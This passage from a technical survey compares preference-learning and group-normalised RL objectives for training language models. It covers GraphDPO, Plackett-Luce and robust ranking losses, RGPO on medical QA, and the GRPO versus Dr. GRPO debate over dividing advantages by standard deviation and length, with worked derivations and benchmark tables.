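Averaged over all ways of breaking the ties, the push is +0.72 for a right solution and −0.43 for a wrong one, as intended. Online training draws new solutions each time, which should cancel much of the noise. An offline dataset with a fixed order repeats the same arbitrary preferences on every pass, and the policy can memorise them.

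*GOPO* (2026) takes a similar approach online. It replaces GRPO's advantages with evenly spaced values from 2 for the best candidate to −2 for the worst. In a group of eight, the fourth candidate gets +0.29. If only three solutions were right and ties were broken arbitrarily, the wrong solution ranked fourth would again get a positive update. GOPO is meant for tasks without a checker, where a reward model's scores rarely tie.

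### Preference graphs

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, remove the need for a full order. Their method, GraphDPO, draws an arrow from each answer to every answer that scored strictly lower, and none between answers with the same score. Each answer with outgoing arrows then contributes one term to the loss:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \,:\, i \to j} e^{s_j}}$$

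This is one stage of the Plackett-Luce model, restricted to the answer and those ranked below it. The total loss is the average of these terms. For example, if eight programs pass 100%, 100%, 60%, 60%, 60%, 0%, 0% and 0% of their tests, they fall into three levels. Of the 28 pairs, 7 are ties and get no arrow, and the other 21 get one. Two programs that pass different tests at the same rate also count as tied.

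The experiments trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models online, with eight answers per problem. APPS is a set of programming problems with hidden tests. DPO used the best and worst of the same eight answers. The GraphDPO row shows results without the optional step of adding a known correct solution to each group.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.9% | 32.8% | 44.2% |
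| DPO | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| GRPO | 85.6% | 84.0% | 68.7% |
| PRO | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LiPO | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| MPO | 90.0% | 84.5% | 67.7% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

PRO, which forces an order on tied answers, beat DPO by 1.8 points on GSM8K but was about level with it on the two harder tests. GraphDPO beat PRO by 3.6 to 5.1 points. A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of ties by using only two answers per problem. Both losses then reduce to DPO except when the answers tie, in which case PRO still ranks one above the other and GraphDPO skips the pair. GraphDPO scored 88.8% on GSM8K and PRO 86.7%, in one run of each. If a policy solves four problems in five, at least 68% of its pairs are ties, so PRO must have trained mostly on arbitrary preferences. It still scored only about two points lower, which suggests that much of the noise canceled out.

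On GSM8K and MATH-500, the checker only marks answers right or wrong, so GraphDPO becomes the Softmax loss that contrasts each right answer with all the wrong ones. It beat MPO by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 2.9 on MATH-500. Leng and colleagues found no such lead for Softmax in their online comparison, possibly because they added a positive-likelihood term to both losses, which GraphDPO lacks.

The starting score on MATH-500 was low, at 32.8%, probably because the model was a version built to reason at length and the researchers limited its answers to 2,000 tokens. Much of the gain under every method probably came from learning to finish within that limit, so the gains are weaker evidence of better reasoning than their size suggests.

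### Partial credit

APPS is the only one of the three benchmarks where the ranking has more than two levels, because the trainer ranks programs by the fraction of tests they pass. GraphDPO also had its largest lead over the next-best method on APPS, at 4.0 points. This fits the idea that a more detailed ranking helps, though GraphDPO also led on the other two benchmarks, where answers were only right or wrong.

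Liu, Sun and colleagues offer more direct evidence by grouping 400 test problems by how many levels the untrained model's eight programs reached. GraphDPO improved the pass rate by 16.8 points on problems in the two-level group, 25.9 points on those with three levels and 36.2 points on those with four or more. But the last group has only 13 problems. The two-level group has 329, but the eight programs reached two or more levels on only 47% of all problems, so this group must include about 210 problems where all eight programs scored the same. Many of these were presumably too easy or too hard to leave much room for improvement. Attributing the larger gains to the extra levels would require a comparison with DPO on the same groups.

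Every APPS problem permits at least three different pass rates, but the eight programs produced three or more on only 17.8% of problems. Pass rates can also be misleading, because a program that passes 60% of its tests may need only one line changed, or it may print an answer that happens to be right for the easy cases.

Graded rubrics also produce levels. For online training, *ODRPO* (2026) splits a graded reward into a series of thresholds, such as "at least 1 mark" and "at least 2 marks". It computes a separate advantage at each threshold and scales it by the gap between the grades. Answers with the same grade then get the same update, without being put in an arbitrary order.

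### Rankings that contain mistakes

When people or reward models supply the ranking, the order exists but may be wrong. Wu and colleagues built a loss that allows for this. It mixes the loss for the observed ranking σ\* with the loss for the worst possible ranking:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma^*) + \rho \max_{\sigma} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma)$$

The constant ρ represents how much one distrusts the ranking. The worst possible ranking always lists the candidates from the lowest current score to the highest, so there is no need to try every ranking. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the observed order has a loss of 0.72 and the reverse order 3.72, so with ρ = 0.05 the robust loss is 0.87. The worst-case term grows as the scores spread out, which discourages the policy from becoming too confident in any order.

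The researchers tested the loss on UltraFeedback, with four responses per prompt and ρ = 0.05. They corrupted the training rankings in two ways. One swapped the two neighbouring responses with the closest scores, and the other moved a lower-ranked response to the top. Both corruptions affected every training ranking. The table shows Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, on uncorrupted test rankings.

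| Training rankings | Qwen3-0.6B: DPO / Plackett-Luce / robust | Qwen3-8B: DPO / Plackett-Luce / robust |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.298 / 0.288 / 0.276 | 0.316 / 0.362 / 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped | 0.261 / 0.244 / 0.262 | 0.281 / 0.322 / 0.327 |
| Wrong response on top | 0.036 / 0.119 / 0.154 | 0.039 / 0.103 / 0.146 |

Swapping near-ties did little damage, but a wrong winner ruined DPO almost completely. The Plackett-Luce loss kept more of the signal, presumably because the rest of the list was still in order. The robust version kept even more, but only with a small ρ. At ρ = 0.10 it did worse than the ordinary Plackett-Luce loss in both wrong-winner tests.

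In online training, where a reward model ranked fresh responses, longer lists did not reliably help. With Qwen3-8B and no correction, GPT-4 chose the policy's response over the dataset's preferred response 25.0% of the time after training on pairs and 23.8% after training on lists of four. With the correction set to ρ = 0.05, the rates were 27.7% for pairs and 28.9% for lists. Most of the gain came from the correction, which also works on pairs. The prompts were general conversation, so the results show how ranking errors affect training but not whether lists improve reasoning.

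The reward gaps can be unreliable even when the order is right. *G3PO* (2026) gives this as the reason GOPO uses ranks, since a reward model trained on comparisons is better at telling which answer is superior than at scoring each one precisely. LiPO-λ and the method for image generators in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) instead treat the gaps as reliable enough to use. The better choice depends on the reward. The fraction of tests passed has a fixed meaning, so its gaps are worth keeping, but the scale of a learned reward may vary from prompt to prompt.

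Sometimes no single scale fits the preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that Bradley-Terry scores exist only if the odds multiply consistently. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 2 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 4 to 1 that A beats C. A judge who attends to clarity in one pair and accuracy in another can easily break this rule, and training then finds only the closest set of preferences that obeys it. The Plackett-Luce model also gives each candidate a single score, so its pairwise odds must obey the same rule.

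### Ranked reasoning in medicine

RPRO is one of the few list-wise methods designed for reasoning. *RGPO* (Hsu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) now calls it Ranking-Guided Preference Optimization. For each medical question, a model writes five chains of reasoning. A language model then scores each chain for coverage, factual accuracy and redundancy. The method multiplies the three scores, counting redundancy against the chain, so that a fluent chain cannot offset a factual error with its other scores. It then keeps the best four chains.

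The training loss has two main parts, plus a KL penalty. The first part is a Bradley-Terry loss averaged over all pairs in the ranking. The second raises or lowers each chain's average log-probability by an amount that depends on its rank. For four chains, the amounts are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Hsu and colleagues added this second part because they think pair-wise losses give the best few candidates nearly equal scores.

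They trained Gemma 2B and tested it on PubMedQA, which contains yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts, and MedQA, which contains questions from the US medical licensing exam. In the table, "refinement" means scoring and filtering chains.

| Training | PubMedQA | MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 55.59% | 36.05% |
| Supervised, with ranking | 56.09% | 35.18% |
| Supervised, with refinement | 57.43% | 37.08% |
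| DPO, with refinement | 59.90% | 38.26% |
| Full method | 60.23% | 42.38% |

Ranking without refinement raised the score by half a point on one test and lowered it by almost a point on the other. The fair comparison for the full method is DPO with the same refinement. The difference is 0.3 points on PubMedQA, well within the 1.4-point standard deviation between training runs. It is 4.1 points on MedQA, which chance would not easily produce. Macro F1, which gives rare answers as much weight as common ones, also rose by 6 points on MedQA and 9 on PubMedQA.

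Hsu and colleagues also report that their model beat models of up to 20 billion parameters at assigning diagnosis codes to hospital records, with 61.5% accuracy against 59.7% for the best of them. They did not include DPO in that test, so we can't tell from it whether ranking helped. Even the MedQA result could come from the rank-based rewards, the use of more chains per question or both. That result is the best evidence here that a ranked list can improve reasoning, but it comes from one small model, and a language model produced the rankings.

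### Whether trained models rank answers correctly

All these losses are meant to make the policy's scores follow the preferred order. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured how far preference training achieves this by counting how often a model assigns the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Models such as Llama 2 Chat, Zephyr and Gemma did so less than 60% of the time on common preference datasets. On one of these datasets, four models scored between 40% and 42%, or 53% to 54% after an adjustment for length. Perfect optimisation of the training objective would have put them 19 to 59 points higher.

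Much of the gap comes from the reference model. DPO rewards a change relative to the reference model, so a policy can reduce the loss substantially while still giving the worse response a higher probability. If the reference model gives the worse response a log-probability that is higher by $c$, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the DPO loss falls to $-\log \sigma(\beta c)$. With β = 0.1 and $c$ = 20, which is quite possible for responses of different lengths, the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.13. In experiments with GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B, DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already ranked correctly. For Pythia, it had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs when the validation loss was lowest.

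These models are old, and the study covers training on pairs. But full rankings do not seem to solve the problem. Wu and colleagues' best result on clean rankings was a τ of 0.362, which means about 68% of pairs were in the right order.

A policy can write good answers without being good at ranking answers it is given. Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and the quality of the model's own responses rose together early in training, but later ranking accuracy kept rising while quality fell. To solve the divisor problem more often, a policy has to put more total probability on correct solutions. Giving H a higher probability than D doesn't affect its accuracy unless learning that preference also makes the correct method more likely.

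## Scoring an answer against others to the same prompt

An outcome checker gives every right answer a 1, however hard the problem. Suppose that later in training the policy solves the divisor problem in seven of eight attempts. It solves a harder problem, which asks how many divisors of 10! are perfect squares (the answer is 30), in only one of eight. Another right answer to the easy problem gives the trainer little information, but a wrong one is a mistake worth correcting. On the hard problem wrong answers are routine, so the single right one is the most useful answer in the group.

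*Contextual normalisation* quantifies this difference with up to two corrections. One subtracts the group's average reward to correct for how often the policy succeeds. On the easy problem, a right answer then scores 1 − 0.875 = +0.125 and a wrong one scores −0.875. On the hard problem, a right answer scores +0.875 and a wrong one scores −0.125.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards adjusts the scores for how much those rewards vary. Both problems have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the division triples all four scores and doesn't change how the two problems compare. A third problem, which the policy solves four times in eight, has a standard deviation of 0.5, so its scores only double. The division therefore gives the easy and hard problems more weight relative to the one solved half the time.

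Dividing by the standard deviation has a more obvious purpose with a reward model. The model might score the answers to one prompt between 2 and 8 and the answers to another between 4.9 and 5.1, and dividing puts both on the same scale. Right-or-wrong marks are already on the same scale for every prompt. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is right, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so it depends only on the average.

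### What a pair cancels

Pairs provide some of the contextual normalisation that Song says they lack. Comparing two answers cancels anything that raises or lowers both scores equally, just as subtraction removes $\log Z(x)$ in DPO. A label that records only the winner also corrects for scale, because it ignores the size of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that GRPO does the same when its groups contain two answers, giving the better answer an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, whatever their rewards. But a single pair cannot show the policy's success rate.

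Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, worked out when the cancellation helps. They studied the training of a reward function $f$ on stored answers that already have numerical scores, with several answers per prompt. The point-wise method fits the scores themselves, and the pair-wise method fits the differences between scores for the same prompt:

$$\big(f(x,y_j) - r_j\big)^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \big((f(x,y_j) - f(x,y_k)) - (r_j - r_k)\big)^2$$

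Lee and colleagues assume that the true reward is the sum of a part that $f$ can learn and a shift $b(x)$ that depends only on the prompt. The shift appears in both $r_j$ and $r_k$, so it cancels out of the pair-wise loss. With the point-wise loss, $f$ has to fit the shift, and if $f$ is too simple to do so, the error bound contains a term that more data does not remove. When the learner chooses from a finite set of functions, the pair-wise bound has no such term. They also construct a case in which the pair-wise learner almost certainly chooses the best answers while the point-wise learner still loses some reward.

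For linear functions, neither method is always better, because pairs are informative only if the answers to a prompt differ. In one simulation with 200 prompts and eight answers to each, one setting gave each answer a 2% chance of being of the less common kind. About 85% of prompts then had eight answers of the same kind and provided no informative pairs. The point-wise method could still compare answers across prompts, and it did better at every rate tested when there was no shift. As the shift grew, the pair-wise method overtook it.

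Lee and colleagues then trained linear scorers on the hidden states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 800 prompts and between 2 and 512 scored answers per prompt. They measured the gap in reward between the best answer and the one each scorer ranked highest. With 64 or more answers per prompt, the pair-wise scorer had a smaller gap under all three reward models they tried. With 512, its gap was 9.7% to 24.0% smaller. The advantage was clear only when each prompt had many answers, which is not what people usually have in mind when they contrast pairs with groups.

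The pair-wise loss in these experiments is also closer to a group-wise one than its name suggests. Write $u_j$ for the error $f(x,y_j) - r_j$ on answer $j$ and $\bar{u}$ for the average error over the $n$ answers to a prompt. Then

$$\sum_{j<k} (u_j - u_k)^2 = n \sum_j (u_j - \bar{u})^2$$

Comparing every pair is therefore the same as subtracting the group's average from each error. GRPO makes that subtraction directly on the rewards.

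### From the policy gradient to GRPO

Let $s_i = \nabla \log \pi(y_i \mid x)$ be the direction in parameter space that makes answer $i$ likelier. A trainer who wants to raise the expected reward needs its gradient. Since $\nabla \pi = \pi \nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an average over the policy's answers, so the trainer can estimate it by sampling $G$ answers and computing $\frac{1}{G}\sum_i r_i s_i$. This is REINFORCE, the oldest method of the family. In the original group of eight solutions to the divisor problem, it raises the probability of A, B and C, while the five wrong solutions contribute nothing to the update.

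The estimate is correct on average but noisy. If the checker gave 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one, REINFORCE would push hard on all eight solutions, and the useful signal would be the small difference between large pushes. Subtracting a constant $b$, called a *baseline*, from every reward fixes this. It does not change the expected gradient, because probabilities always sum to 1:

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

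The argument holds only if the baseline does not depend on the answer being scored. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) meets this condition by using the average reward of the other $G-1$ answers as the baseline. For solution A, two of the other seven answers are right, so its advantage is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71. For D, three of the other seven are right, so its advantage is −3/7 = −0.43.

Subtracting the average of the whole group looks like a violation, since the average includes the answer's own reward. It turns out to be harmless. If $b_i$ is the leave-one-out average, the total reward is $r_i + (G-1)b_i$, and dividing by $G$ gives the group mean $\mu$. Hence

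$$r_i - \mu = \frac{G-1}{G}(r_i - b_i)$$

All advantages shrink by the same factor, 7/8 in a group of eight, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up for it. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation σ:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

| Advantage | Three of eight right: right / wrong | One of eight right: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Leave-one-out mean | +0.71 / −0.43 | +1.00 / −0.14 |
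| Group mean | +0.63 / −0.38 | +0.88 / −0.13 |
| GRPO | +1.29 / −0.77 | +2.65 / −0.38 |

### DeepSeekMath and DeepSeek-R1

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced GRPO mainly to save memory. The standard method at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second model to predict the expected reward at each token and uses the prediction as the baseline. That model is usually about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train when the only reward comes at the end of the answer. GRPO replaces it with the group mean. The rest of the objective comes largely from PPO:

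$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_i \frac{1}{|y_i|} \sum_t \min\big( \rho_{i,t} A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t}, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i \big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}$$

Here $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token $t$ under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and $|y_i|$ is the answer's length in tokens. Clipping stops the objective from rewarding large changes in this ratio. The ratio is 1 right after sampling, so clipping has no effect on the first update.

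Shao and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model that had already received supervised training in mathematics. They sampled 64 answers to each question, drawn from a set of about 144,000, and scored the answers with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test outside the training data.

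The accuracy of the majority vote over several samples also improved, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not. Shao and colleagues concluded that GRPO had increased the frequency of right answers the model could already find, without giving it new abilities. In a test on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat an online method that trains only on right answers and weights them equally. GRPO also penalises wrong answers and uses graded rewards, so the result does not isolate the effect of normalising within the group.

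GRPO became widely known in 2025 through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from a 685-billion-parameter base model without first showing it worked examples. The model's answers grew steadily longer during training, which many researchers took as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned this in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, after finding that the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's verify" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero did so more often, but its answers weren't necessarily more accurate when they contained more self-reflection.

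They also showed how much a measured gain can depend on the starting point. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% when the question was placed in the template used for R1-Zero. With a suitable set of training questions, reinforcement learning raised the average to about 40% in both cases. This is a gain of about 7 points without the template and 32 with it, but much of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

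### A group update as a weighted contrast

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's update has a simple form. Suppose $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, with $k$ neither 0 nor $G$. The mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sigma = \sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$, so there are only two possible advantages:

$$A_{\text{right}} = \frac{G-k}{G\sigma}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\frac{k}{G\sigma}$$

Let $\bar{s}_{\text{right}}$ and $\bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$ be the average gradients $s_i$ of the right and the wrong answers. The $k$ right answers contribute $k A_{\text{right}} \bar{s}_{\text{right}}$ in total and the $G-k$ wrong ones $(G-k) A_{\text{wrong}} \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}$, which gives

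$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_i A_i s_i = \frac{k(G-k)}{G^2 \sigma} \left( \bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} \right) = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G} \left( \bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}} \right)$$

The last step uses $k(G-k)/G^2 = \sigma^2$. So $\sigma$, which GRPO divides by, also multiplies the whole update. It is 0.33 with one right answer in eight, 0.48 with three and 0.5 with four. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, there is no contrast and no update.

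Bay and Yearick (2026) call this the group-standard-deviation identity in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) had already stated the formula in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, crediting an earlier paper. The identity holds for the first update on fresh answers, ignoring the KL penalty. It also holds with GRPO's division by length if each $s_i$ is divided by the answer's length before averaging.

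Bay and Yearick describe σ as the size of the update, which is true in their simplified model, where each prompt has a single parameter and the contrast always equals 1. In a language model, the length of the contrast varies. If the right and wrong solutions share most of their text, their average gradients may be close together, and the update can be small even when the group is evenly split.

The contrast also connects GRPO to pair-wise methods, because All-Pairs DPO initially moves the model in the same direction. At the start of training, All-Pairs gives every mixed group the same weight, while GRPO multiplies the contrast by σ. For checked answers, then, GRPO's contextual normalisation weights each prompt by a single number.

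### How the division changes the objective

Liu, Chen and colleagues object to dividing by σ. Without the division, the update is $\sigma^2$ times the same contrast, which they argue is correct because it follows the gradient of the success rate. Dividing by σ gives extra weight to problems with a low spread, which are the very easy and very hard ones. They call this a *difficulty bias*. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), only subtracts the group mean, so its advantages equal RLOO's up to a constant factor.

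In the limit of large groups, one can calculate what GRPO maximises instead. Let $p$ be the policy's success rate on a prompt, and let $m_{\text{right}}$ and $m_{\text{wrong}}$ be the expected gradients of right and wrong answers. The policy gradient gives $\nabla p = p\, m_{\text{right}}$. The baseline argument shows that the average gradient over all answers is zero, so $p\, m_{\text{right}} + (1-p)\, m_{\text{wrong}} = 0$. Combining the two equations gives

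$$m_{\text{right}} - m_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

Multiplying by $\sigma^2 = p(1-p)$ gives $\nabla p$, so Dr. GRPO follows the success rate itself. Multiplying by $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla \left( 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p} \right)$$

GRPO therefore maximises $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$, as Thrampoulidis and colleagues showed. Statisticians have long used this function to analyse proportions because it makes the noise in an observed success rate about equal whether the true rate is high or low. Raising a prompt's success rate from 50% to 55% increases the function by 0.10, while raising it from 5% to 10%, or from 90% to 95%, increases the function by 0.19. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every problem. They lead to different policies when progress on one problem comes at the expense of progress on another, or when training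 stops early.

Despite the difficulty bias, evenly split groups still have the largest multiplier under GRPO, though their lead over a group with one right answer in eight falls from a factor of 2.3 to 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, states that very easy and very hard prompts get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the rarer kind of answer. With one right answer in eight, the right answer gets +2.65, the seven wrong ones get −0.38 each, and the average size is 0.66. In an evenly split group, every answer gets +1 or −1.

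Bay and Yearick estimated the effect of GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards on Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that includes Llama-3.1-8B's success rate $p$ over 64 attempts at each problem. They took a prompt's share of the total gradient to be proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ under GRPO and to $p(1-p)$ under Dr. GRPO, which omits the division. Problems with a success rate below 10% or above 90% receive 13.9% of the total gradient without the division and 24.7% with it. The share going to problems with a success rate between 40% and 60% falls from 22.8% to 17.5%.

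These figures are for very large groups. When Bay and Yearick simulated groups of eight, using 6,000 one-parameter prompts in place of a language model, the share of the extreme problems rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%. A policy that solves a problem 5% of the time will get all eight attempts wrong about two thirds of the time. Such a group produces no update, so dividing by the standard deviation can't give it more weight. In groups of two, the division has no effect on the objective, because every mixed pair has the same standard deviation of one half. GRPO then optimizes the plain success rate, and it approaches the arcsine objective only as groups grow.

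In the same simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99 after 150 steps, and Dr. GRPO raised it to 0.88. Since σ is at most one half, GRPO's division by σ at least doubles every update. Part of the difference may therefore come from larger updates overall rather than from the change in how prompts are weighted against each other.

A trainer can also choose the balance directly. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show how to derive the weight for any increasing function of the success rate. They also analyse the existing practice of multiplying GRPO's update by the fraction of wrong answers, which moves weight from easy problems to hard ones. The table gives the multiplier of the contrast in each case.

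| Right answers out of eight | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| GRPO | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| GRPO × fraction wrong | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.04 |

GRPO gives the same multiplier to a problem the policy almost always solves as to one it almost never solves. The last row is probably a better fit for a trainer who mainly wants to extend what the policy can do. Such a trainer could instead maximise the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts succeeds, which favours hard problems even more strongly. GRPO failed to improve this measure in *DeepSeekMath*. The chance is $1 - (1-p)^K$, so its gradient is $K(1-p)^{K-1} \nabla p$. With $K = 8$, the factor in front of $\nabla p$ is 5.6 for a problem with a 5% success rate and 0.06 for one with 50%.

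### Dividing by length

GRPO's objective also divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. In the group with three right solutions, every token of a wrong 500-token solution gets a push of −0.77/500, or −0.0015. If the wrong solution is 2,000 tokens long, the push on each token is only −0.0004. Among right solutions, shorter ones get a stronger positive push per token. Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that this teaches the policy to write short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong. Dr. GRPO divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum length allowed.

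Dividing an answer's loss by its length predates GRPO. "Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training: A Critical Perspective" found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although PPO's own formula doesn't contain it. The paper suggests that programmers may have carried it over from pre-training, where every text block has the same length and the division makes no difference.

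To test the remedy, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew longer under both methods as rewards rose. After rewards levelled off, answers kept growing only under GRPO. On five test sets, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. Some of the lengthening that people admired in R1-style training may therefore be an artefact of the loss, though the early growth under both methods suggests that longer answers were partly useful.

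*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and also reports that supervised training on both right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than training on right answers alone.

The main Dr. GRPO experiment removes both divisions at once, so it doesn't show whether dividing by the standard deviation helps or hurts accuracy. The change in length does fit the argument about dividing by length. Neither correction has become standard. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains models to use tools in mathematics, still defines GRPO with both divisions.

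### When small differences become large advantages

A stronger objection to dividing by the standard deviation applies when the reward has more than one part. Suppose all eight answers to a problem are wrong, and the trainer adds a bonus of 0.01 to the shortest. The standard deviation is then only 0.0033, and the division turns the bonus into an advantage of +2.65, the same as a lone right answer in a group of eight would receive. Without the division, the advantage would be about 0.009. *EFRame* (2025) warns that training can then reward wrong answers for being short and penalise right ones for being long, so its experiments use purely right-or-wrong rewards wherever possible.

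Vojnovic and Yun's analysis shows where this leads if training continues until the policy stops changing. Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Under GRPO, ignoring clipping, every answer that keeps some probability satisfies

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{1 - \left( \mathcal{P}(y) - \bar{\mathcal{P}} \right)/\beta}$$

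where $\mathcal{P}(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage in a group whose other members come from the policy, and $\bar{\mathcal{P}}$ is the average of $\mathcal{P}$ over the policy's answers. The reward enters only through the normalised advantage, so its scale disappears.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, the reference model gives the better one a probability of 10%, and β is 0.04, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*. If the better answer's reward is higher by 1, both the ordinary objective and GRPO train the model to choose it almost every time. If its reward is higher by only 0.01, the ordinary objective raises its probability to 12.5%. GRPO raises it to 96% with groups of two and to 99.9% with very large groups, the same as for a gap of 1.

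Leaving out the division restores the influence of the gap. Vojnovic and Yun also find that GRPO's KL penalty acts like a divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. Changing both the division and the penalty gives an objective similar to the ordinary one. If a checker gives only zeros and ones, the gap is always 1, and the objection to the division largely disappears. The objection matters for reward models, because small differences in their scores may be mostly noise.

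### The case for keeping the division

*Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defends dividing by σ as a way of choosing a step size for each prompt. In their theoretical model, the *curvature* of a prompt's success rate $p$, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the parameters move, is at most a constant times $p(1-p)$. Curvature can therefore be highest for evenly split prompts, and must be low for prompts the model almost always or almost never solves. Lower curvature makes longer steps safer, and dividing by σ lengthens the steps most on these low-curvature prompts. The division may therefore be a sensible way to reach the same goal faster, even though it looks like a bias in the objective.

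They prove an upper bound on how slowly training converges. Dividing by the standard deviation multiplies this bound by 2.5 times the average standard deviation, so it improves the bound if that average is below 0.4, the standard deviation at a success rate of 20% or 80%. If half the answers to every prompt were correct, the division would make the bound worse. The proof assumes exact gradients, a single correct answer per question and prompts whose updates do not interfere with one another. In practice, the updates barely interfered early in training but interfered more later. The measured correlation between curvature and reward variance was moderate, at 0.41.

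Their experiments are more useful than Dr. GRPO's for judging the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, because the methods they compare use the same sampling, group-mean baseline and optimiser. One version divides by each prompt's standard deviation, another divides by the whole batch's, and a third does not divide. Dividing by a single number for the batch does not change the relative weight of its prompts.

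On GSM8K with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the three versions performed about equally for the first 100 steps. By step 300, the version that divides by each prompt's own standard deviation led the undivided version by about 3 points of training accuracy on easy problems and about 7 on hard ones. The gap then narrowed but did not close. The per-prompt version also beat the one that divides by the batch-wide standard deviation, so its advantage probably comes from the balance between prompts and not just from larger updates.

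With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the result depended on the training problems. When Ge and colleagues trained on the harder MATH levels and tested on AMC, a school mathematics competition, the per-prompt version scored highest and the undivided one lowest, but they ran each version only once. When they trained on all MATH levels, most of which the model could already solve, the three versions scored within one standard deviation of one another over three runs. Most groups then gave no update, and the remaining prompts were too similar for weighting them differently to matter.

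In that last setting, a variant called IS-GRPO did better than the version without the division, especially early on. IS-GRPO keeps the division and selects problems in proportion to their recent standard deviation, so it stops sampling problems the model always solves.

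## Whether a group does more than a pair

If GRPO's update is a contrast between right and wrong answers, a trainer needs only one of each to compute it. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) draw this conclusion in *It Takes Two*. They argue that groups work because they supply contrasts, and that a larger group mainly makes the contrast less noisy. If they are right, much of the computation used for groups of 16 or 64 is unnecessary, at least for problems with an outcome checker.

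### GRPO written as pairs

The argument starts from the form of the update. With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO moves the model along the average gradient of the right answers minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the group's standard deviation σ. Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, rewrite the difference between the two averages as a sum over pairs. Leaving out clipping, and writing $s_i$ for the gradient of answer $i$'s log-probability, the update is

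$$\sigma\left(\bar{s}_{\text{right}} - \bar{s}_{\text{wrong}}\right) = \frac{\sigma}{k(G-k)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} (s_i - s_j)$$

where $i$ runs over the right answers and $j$ over the wrong ones. With three right solutions out of eight, each of the 15 pairs gets a weight of 0.48/15, or 0.032.

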